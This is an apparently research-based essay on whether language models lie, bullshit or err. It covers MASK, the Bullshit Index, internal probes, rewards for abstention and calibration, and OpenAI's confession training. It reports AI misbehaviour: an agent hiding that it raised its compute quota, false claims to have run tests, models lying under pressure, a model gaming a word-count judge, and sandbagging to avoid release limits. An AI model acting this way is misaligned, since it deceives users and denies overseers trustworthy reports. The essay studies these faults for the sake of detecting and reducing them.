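By the standard definition, a liar says something they believe is false, intending the listener to accept it as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argue that, for testing purposes, a model has a belief if it answers a question consistently and the answer guides what it writes elsewhere. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will send a traveller there when asked for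 directions to the capital. If it names another city when a prompt gives it a reason to, it has contradicted its own belief. The agent that raised its computing quota and then told an administrator it had kept to the limit fits this description well, because the command it had used to raise the quota was in its input.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used *bullshit* for speech produced with indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter always misrepresents what he is doing. For example, an exam candidate who confidently fills a page with names and dates may get some right, but is only pretending to report knowledge.

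Someone who misremembers a date and sincerely reports it has made an honest error. Ren and colleagues allow that a model can also hold a false belief and state it honestly. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues supports treating many fabrications as honest errors, because it predicts false statements even from a model that learned only from true ones. Some writers, including Williams and Bayne (2024) in *Chatting with Bots*, prefer the word *confabulation* to *hallucination*. Confabulation is the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive anyone.

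### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the best-known case for calling ChatGPT's output bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.

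"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is meant to produce text that a person might plausibly have written. True sentences are often plausible, so ChatGPT can be right far more often than chance without being designed to tell the truth.

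The claim about hard bullshit is more tentative. The three philosophers compare ChatGPT's training to artificial selection, such as animal breeding, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a system goals. If ChatGPT's goal is to pass for a normal conversation partner, it misleads people about what it is doing. The three philosophers also reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests faulty perception and encourages developers to expect too much from connecting models to better sources.

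Their account of training leaves out much of what happens after pretraining. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) accept that a model fine-tuned for correctness may have a "descriptive function", meaning that its outputs serve to describe how things are. If training can give a model the goal of seeming human, training against an answer key could also give it the goal of being right. A reward for accuracy alone would then favour true answers but not admissions of ignorance, while a reward based on raters' preferences would favour whatever convinces the rater. Whether a model is indifferent to truth would therefore depend on how its developer trained it.

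The label "soft bullshit" also applies to every output, including the correct ones, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept. It therefore can't explain why a model is reliable about capital cities and unreliable about birthdays.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, contends that earlier replies by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan miss the argument or answer only part of it. Routledge draws on theories of what it means for a tool to have a function, and concludes that the charge of bullshit has implausible implications. Routledge also argues that, in education, this rhetoric undermines efforts to reduce the harm that chatbots do and hides their possible benefits.

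### Whether a model can assert anything

All three descriptions assume a speaker who puts something forward as true, and several philosophers deny that chatbots can do this. Butlin and Viebahn argue that an entity can assert only if others can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. Williams and Bayne divide this into three conditions: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition, and RLHF might let some meet the second. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that losing credibility could harm. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to this feedback without being sanctioned.

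Tiehen objects, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, that language models can't understand causal relations and therefore can't understand other minds, which Tiehen considers necessary for any speech act. Mallory's (2023) objection, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, is that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, though meaningful within a kind of make-believe. People can still learn about the world from the output, much as they do from a scientific instrument.

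Williams and Bayne take these objections seriously but think that denying outright that chatbots make assertions fails to explain how chatbots behave and how people use them. Chatbots defend their claims, give reasons and retract statements when challenged. People also worry less about falsehoods in a story they asked for than in an answer to a factual question, which suggests that they take the answer to be presented as fact. As a compromise, Williams and Bayne propose the category of *proto-assertion*, based on how people develop the ability to assert.

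Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for a person or company doesn't settle who is responsible for its false outputs. Responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

If chatbots can't assert, none of their outputs is strictly a lie. Researchers can still measure whether an output contradicts information the model has, and whether training makes such contradictions more common.

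### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference directly. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between a model's belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, and its claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". To estimate the belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to the first token of each answer. A sincere speaker's claims follow its beliefs, so r is close to +1. A speaker who always claims the opposite of what it believes has an r close to −1. Both get an index near 0, while a speaker whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs gets an index near 1.

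In the main experiment, an assistant in a simulated shop helped a customer choose among three products. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, information that the product lacked it, or no information either way. The table shows what Llama 3 8B claimed before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed the feature was absent |
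|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made the model less committed to reporting the facts but didn't confuse it about them. Effects were much smaller on BullshitEval, their set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, where unverified claims rose by about 9.4%, compared with 55.6% in the shop.

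The same training increased two different faults, shown in the last two rows of the table. An assistant that promises the feature without any information about it has made something up. Promising the feature after reading that the product lacks it is closer to lying, because the assistant is contradicting information it has.

The index can't tell these faults apart, and it can also mistake lying for indifference. Imagine a salesperson who knows for certain which products have a feature, and half of them do. The salesperson tells the truth about those, and falsely claims that a share l of the others have it too. The index is then

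1 − √((1 − l) / (1 + l))

The index is 0.67 if l is 80% and 0.93 if l is 99%. The salesperson always knows the truth and hides it to make a sale, as ordinary liars do. But r would be near −1 only for someone who also denied that a product had the feature when the truth would have sold it.

More generally, a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will tend to get a high index, whatever the reason. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect from the table. If we use the recorded facts in place of the model's beliefs and leave out the cases without information, the index rises from 0.24 to 0.60. Suppose RLHF had only made the model more inclined to say yes, without weakening its ability to tell products with the feature from those without it. In the simplest statistical model of yes-or-no judgements, it would have falsely claimed the feature for about 37% of the products that lacked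 it, instead of the actual 67.9%, and the index would have been about 0.35. The greater inclination to say yes therefore accounts for a little under a third of the rise.

The rest reflects a weaker link between what the model was told and what it claimed. A speaker wholly indifferent to truth would have promised the feature equally often in all three rows, and this model didn't. Its behaviour is consistent with either partial indifference or selective lying. The belief estimates are also uncertain, because post-training can distort a model's probabilities, as it did GPT-4's.

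### MASK and the difference between honesty and accuracy

The usual factual tests can't distinguish a lie from an error. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier honesty benchmarks often failed to distinguish ignorance from deception. MASK, by Ren and colleagues, avoids this by comparing what a model writes under pressure with its answer when it has no reason to deceive.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model an incentive to misstate the fact. The model then answers three neutral questions about it, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree with each other but not with the statement made under pressure, the model has lied. If they disagree with each other, or the model doesn't know, it has "no belief" and can't have lied. Accuracy is scored separately by comparing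 the belief with the truth. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists several types of pressure, including requests for made-up statistics and chances to double down on an earlier falsehood.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). DeepSeek-R1, which had reasoning-focused training, lied less often than DeepSeek-V3, which did not (42.9% versus 53.5%).

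Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60 across 27 models. Part of the fall in honesty could come from how it is measured. The lie rate is a share of all examples, so a model with no beliefs to contradict gets a perfect honesty score. Larger models hold more consistent beliefs, so they have more opportunities to lie.

MASK also doesn't test whether models intend to deceive, because the researchers built that intention into the scenarios. In some of them, the model drafts a statement that could mislead other people but doesn't deceive the user who asked for it. When asked afterwards, models often admitted that they had lied, but such admissions are weak evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether the models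 noticed anything. Some did, though the ability was highly unreliable.

The benchmark gives good evidence that models will contradict what they consistently say elsewhere. It reveals little about ordinary fabrication, because it excludes the "no belief" category, which many invented facts fall into.

### What models register when they fabricate

Researchers have looked at models' confidence and internal activity to see whether a fabricating model has any sign that it lacks the answer. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that models can distinguish questions they are likely to answer correctly from those they aren't. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) then trained classifiers, called *probes*, on models' internal activity. These predicted whether a statement was true more accurately than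 the probability the model gave to the statement did, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). Later probes could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be right.

In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can lead to fabrication. By default, one group of internal features pushes the model to say it can't answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. When a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, this suppression can still happen, and the model then invents an answer.

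*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models, shows that a model can recognise a name without reliably knowing facts about it. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar name, two simple measures of how widely a model's internal activity was spread ranked the pair correctly 94% to 98% of the time, at every model size. Yet the models wrote "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. Reliability on questions about familiar athletes rose from 0 out of 42 in the smallest model to 19 out of 42 in the largest, but none of the measures tracked this improvement.

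Post-training can't be the only reason that models fail to express such signals in their answers. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a small model trained only to predict classical Chinese text. Invented historical events were less predictable to the model than real ones, by a factor of 2.39 on a standard measure. This gap grew during training, but the model did not express doubt more often. It even expressed more doubt about questions it could answer than about those it couldn't, because expressions of doubt in classical texts are often a matter of style.

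A signal that a probe can read may also have little influence on what the model writes. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied Google's small Gemma models, whose internal activity separated real names from fake ones and well-known names from obscure ones. But the pattern that revealed an unfamiliar name differed from the one that controlled whether the model fabricated. This makes it hard to call the signal a belief under Ren and colleagues' definition, which requires a belief to guide what the model writes.

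Confident errors are harder to detect. *DECK* (2026) studied questions that a model couldn't answer but to which it repeatedly gave the same confident, invented answer. Repeated sampling, token probabilities and a second model acting as judge all failed to detect these inventions. Probes at two points inside the network did slightly better than chance, ranking pairs correctly 63% and 61% of the time, but probing at a third point did no better than chance. Some fabrications may therefore be close to honest errors, with almost nothing inside the model to mark them as doubtful.

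Falsehoods that contradict what a model knows are easier to find. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) trained probes only on falsehoods that contradicted information in the prompt, but the probes also detected falsehoods that contradicted the model's own knowledge, including politically motivated ones. In all but the smallest model, they correctly ranked pairs of true and politically motivated false statements at least 98% of the time. They scored only 63% on a model that researchers had built to hide its mathematical ability.

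High scores don't always mean that a probe detects lying, however. Some researchers train probes to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that, if both instructions are equally common, the label "told to deceive" matches actual lying at a rate of

½ × [(1 − h) + d]

where h is how often the model lies when told to be honest and d is how often it lies when told to deceive. With h at 10% and d at 60%, a probe that only recognised the instruction would appear to detect lies 75% of the time. When the researchers tested such probes on the model's own answers, they didn't consistently rank lies above honest statements.

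### An invented birthday

The open model that gave three dates for Kalai's birthday wasn't lying by MASK's rules, which count a model as having no belief if it answers a neutral question inconsistently. There is a case for calling its answers lies, but only if the model represents the odds of being wrong in some form when it answers. Anyone who picks a birthday at random should be 99.7% sure it is wrong, and stating it as fact looks much like saying something one believes to be false.

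DeepSeek's default chat model stopped inventing a birthday once the prompt let it say it didn't know, which suggests that at least some invented birthdays aren't sincere mistakes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Moon found that an explicit option to abstain can make small models abstain on nearly everything.

A model's internal activity could show whether its invented dates are honest errors or bullshit. If nothing in that activity separates invented dates from remembered ones, they are honest errors. Penalties can't then teach the model which dates to withhold, and the remedy is to supply the missing information, for instance through search. If a probe can separate them, the model has evidence of its own ignorance and answers anyway. Bullshit is then the better word, or confabulation if one wants to avoid suggesting an attitude, and training should reward the model for using that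 evidence. A developer could also use the probe to warn users, but ordinary users can't run it themselves. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual interface gives them only the finished text.

### An invented court case

When a language model invents a legal case, it gives party names, a court, a year and often a quotation. These details imply that someone looked the case up, so the output misrepresents both the law and how the model produced the citation. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classifies deception by what it is about, and lists invented citations under claims about where information came from, separately from false claims about the world.

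Inventing a convincing legal citation without regard for whether the case exists is close to what Frankfurt calls bullshit, and preference training can reward it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF made invented evidence more convincing without making the answers more correct. If preference training is the cause of invented citations, giving the model more legal text would help only in part. The grader would also have to look up each citation and reward it only if the case exists.

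Whether a model's false statement is a lie, bullshit or an honest error depends on the circumstances. A model that mixes up the names of two real court cases may have made an honest error, which a better memory or a database could correct. A research tool that has just searched a database for a case, failed to find it and cites it anyway has contradicted its own input, which is closer to lying.

When a brief cites cases invented by a language model, the lawyer who signed it can be held responsible, and a fine can deter lawyers from doing this. Butlin and Viebahn consider whether people use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, and a lawyer who signs a brief presents its citations as real. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* found that the lawyers had avoided learning the truth, so they were indifferent to it in the ordinary sense, whatever one thinks of ChatGPT's state of mind.

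### A false claim to have run code

Missing knowledge is a weak explanation when a model falsely reports a test run, because the record of what it ran is usually in its input. The first condition for a lie, knowing that the claim is false, is therefore easier to meet than when a model gets someone's birthday wrong. *Telling FIBS* trained its probes on similar falsehoods, which contradict information in the prompt, so probes might also help to catch false reports of test runs.

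Intention is harder to establish. A model may write "I ran the tests" because that sentence usually follows finished code in its training text, regardless of whether it is true here, which would be bullshit. o3's later explanations to users are even less clear, because the model no longer had its earlier reasoning and may have been guessing at what it had done.

One could test for deception by varying what the user can see. If a model reports imaginary test runs equally often whether or not it has been told that the user can read the log, habit is the more likely explanation. If the false reports appear mainly when the log is hidden, the model is considering what the user can find out, which is much stronger evidence of lying. Højmark and colleagues used a similar logic when they varied what o3 believed about its grader.

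Checking the message against the log would help in either case, because it removes the reward for a false report. But if the model adapts to what its reader can see, developers can't rely on good behaviour under visible checks. They would also need checks the model doesn't know about and records it can't alter.

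## Training that pays for admitting uncertainty

If a model has some sign that it lacks an answer, the right reward could train it to act on that sign. Researchers have tried rewarding models for abstaining, for stating their confidence accurately, for agreeing with retrieved documents and for reporting honestly on their own answers.

### One point, zero or minus one

The simplest design uses the one-point error penalty during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

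The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. The table gives averages over CRAG and three other sets of questions, which the models answered from memory. Abstentions are the responses left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

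| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, three levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three levels | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Llama gave 16% fewer right answers with the three-level reward than with the accuracy-only reward, but 68% fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave 35% fewer right answers, a considerable loss, and 82% fewer wrong ones. Random abstention would have reduced right and wrong answers at the same rate, so much of the guessing in these two models came from the incentive.

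With retrieved documents, the three-level reward still led to fewer right answers than the accuracy-only reward, but Llama improved on its results before training. On CRAG, its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, compared with 60.3% under the accuracy-only reward, and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the changes were smaller.

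The team also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
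| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of zero for abstaining, which gives the best result when they subtract wrong answers from right ones. But that measure uses the same scale as the reward, so it also counts an abstention as zero. If a user valued an abstention at half a point, the model in the last row would score slightly higher than the one in the middle row (51.6 against 49.2 per hundred questions). The best reward therefore depends on the use, which is also the reason for stating the penalty in the prompt.

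The method depends heavily on its checker. When the researchers replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a checker accepts only 60% of right answers, a model must be more than 83% sure of its answer before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Under accuracy-only grading, the same fault would lower the reward for answering but could never make abstaining the better choice.

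### Paying for accurate confidence

An abstention reward builds a single threshold into the model. If the model states its confidence instead, each user or developer can choose a threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure long used to grade weather forecasts.

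Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.36. If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 or −0.81, an average of 0.27. Stating 30% also averages 0.27. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

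Some other rules for scoring confidence lack this second property. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative average reward, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. Damani and colleagues tested this on a game where the model had to predict the next draw from five options. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly.

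The logarithmic version was 59.5% accurate on real questions and did not collapse. Training did collapse when the reward was for calibration alone, because the model learned to write empty or trivial answers and claim no confidence in them.

For the main experiment, the team trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

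| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: right | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Accuracy and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Training with the Brier score barely lowered accuracy, but it also removed almost no errors. The model always answers, and it got 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Users would see fewer false answers only if the developer withheld those with low confidence. On the six other datasets, the stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Any threshold would therefore let through many errors and block many right answers.

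Damani and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining. When they told the resulting model to answer every question, it matched the Brier version's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 31 points. They explain that an abstention reward teaches a model whether its confidence is above the threshold, but not by how much.

### Checking answers against documents

These rewards need a known answer to each question, which most requests to a chatbot lack. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead had a checking model compare the entire response with passages from web pages collected for that prompt. The reward was 1 if the checking model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

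"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer. The reward alone would therefore make it optimal to abstain on every question that the model might get wrong. What prevents this is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best compromise between the two gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

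where β is the weight of the penalty. Right answers and abstentions get the same boost, so the ratio between them stays the same while wrong answers shrink. Suppose a model starts with 20% right answers, 70% wrong ones and 10% abstentions on some question. If training removed all the wrong answers, it would be right 67% of the time and abstain 33% of the time.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA and the science questions in GPQA when its instructions allowed it to abstain. The shares of right answers and abstentions before training are calculated from its error rate and its accuracy on attempted questions.

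| Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before → after | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% |
| GPQA, before → after | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% |

When Chen and colleagues prompted the trained model to guess, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training. So the drops of 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points came mostly from the model refusing questions it could have answered, rather than losing the answers in training. Accuracy in mathematics and programming hardly changed.

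### Keeping long answers useful

In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful detail without refusing the whole request. After the same training, the average number of claims in a Qwen3-8B biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. By the team's measure, 45.8% of the claims in its biographies were still incorrect, down from 76.2%.

This selectivity can turn into evasion. The model loses the whole reward if it makes one false claim, so adding a claim can never raise its chance of earning the reward. With a weak KL penalty, the model began to write short, uninformative answers, and the team had to triple the penalty to stop this.

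A reward based on the share of true claims can also encourage a model to state facts that don't answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The reward in that study was designed to prevent both short and irrelevant answers:

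reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μw

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that search results support. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, w is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The "+ 1" in the first term already discourages very short answers, since a single true claim scores 0.5 and nine out of nine score 0.9. Under this term alone, adding a claim raises the average reward only if its chance of being supported is above F/(T + 1), which is 73% for an answer with eight supported claims out of ten. A model can therefore raise its reward by dropping doubtful details, but also by adding obvious truths.

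The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Share of true claims | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
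| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second version had the best factuality score and the least useful answers, because the model padded them with general statements. Comparing each answer with the original model's (μ = 0.1) largely fixed this, and the study's main model uses no separate reward for detail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly protects quality with a reward model trained on preferences and a penalty for excessive length.

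These safeguards again rely on a judge that can be wrong. If it gives higher scores to answers that only look complete, it will reward some of the same habits that RLHF rewards. The team did not have people check the results because of the cost, which an earlier study had put at about $4 per answer. They used a stronger judge for the final test than for training, so the model had not simply learned what the training judge scored highly.

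### Questions unlike the training data

The effects of training with the three-level reward carried over to other sets of short questions. The table shows results for the Llama model trained on CRAG when it answered from memory. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and the questions in MuSiQue take several steps to answer.

| Questions | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right, as a share of attempts, after |
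|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 59% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 34% |

Errors fell sharply on all four sets, while right answers fell only slightly. On MuSiQue, the model became more cautious, but only about a third of its attempted answers were right. It would have scored higher by abstaining on all of these questions, because answering scores better than abstaining only when more than 50% of attempted answers are right.

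An older method, R-Tuning, generalised much less well. It fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in every sampled attempt (here, 256). After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved only 2.4%, down from 83% before training. With the three-level reward, it solved 84.6%, answered 12.7% incorrectly and abstained on 2.7%. One likely reason is that GRPO penalises abstention whenever most of the other attempts at a question succeed, whereas R-Tuning uses fixed labels.

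Stated confidence is less reliable outside the training data. The model trained with the Brier reward had a calibration error of 21 points on other datasets, which is too high for a user to take its percentages literally. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

Training on mathematics also had a side effect on other subjects. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned one model on examples of reasoning about uncertainty, then trained it on mathematics problems with the Brier reward. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

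The evidence for long answers covers more kinds of question. The main model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* improved on all six sets of prompts, but its factual accuracy still varied widely between them. Search results supported 79.4% of its claims about objects and concepts, compared with 47.1% of its claims in biographies. Training on factuality therefore helps with unfamiliar people too, but many errors about them are still likely.

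### Confessions

OpenAI tried rewarding honesty in a separate report instead of in the main answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI used a system message to request a "confession". The model had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it had followed them, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored only this report. Admitting a fault never lowered the reward for the answer and could raise the reward for the confession.

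Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why confession training might favour honesty even if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Suppose also that denying this in the confession would fool the judge half the time. If the model can show how it cheated, and the judge accepts this more than half the time, admitting to cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

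An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its length, which fooled the judge. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had broken them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of those violations unconfessed.

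After training, the model was less often unsure whether it had misbehaved and more often named the instruction it had broken. But its confessions appeared to get worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a restriction on its release.

For fabrication, the main weakness is that a model can confess only what it can recognise. Barak and colleagues report that most failures occurred when the model was genuinely confused. A model should therefore confess more readily to reporting a test run that never happened than to inventing a birthday it states with full confidence. The judge has a similar problem, because it can easily verify an admission of a particular fault but would have to check the whole answer to verify that it has none.

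A confession also doesn't turn a false answer into an abstention. OpenAI describes the method as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it, so someone has to read the report and act on it. The separate reward is meant to leave the main answer unaffected, but *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that both outputs use the same parameters, so confession training could in theory make answers worse. The paper's method trains a small set of added parameters to produce the honest reports, and these stay inactive while the model writes its main answer.

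Simply asking for a report may achieve less. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), the model received no special training and wrote its report together with its answer. The report mirrored the answer, so it would add little when the answer was misleading.

### Use in released models

OpenAI has used a related reward in a released product, GPT-5, which it trained to admit when a task was impossible. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini but made far fewer errors. This fits the trade-off in the experiments above, but the two products differ in too many ways to attribute the result to a particular reward.

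Confessions were at an early stage in January 2026. Because the judge doesn't need to know the correct answer, Barak and colleagues hoped to add confessions to all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning, not just special safety exercises. Their experiments had used relatively little computing power, and they wanted to test whether the results would hold with more.
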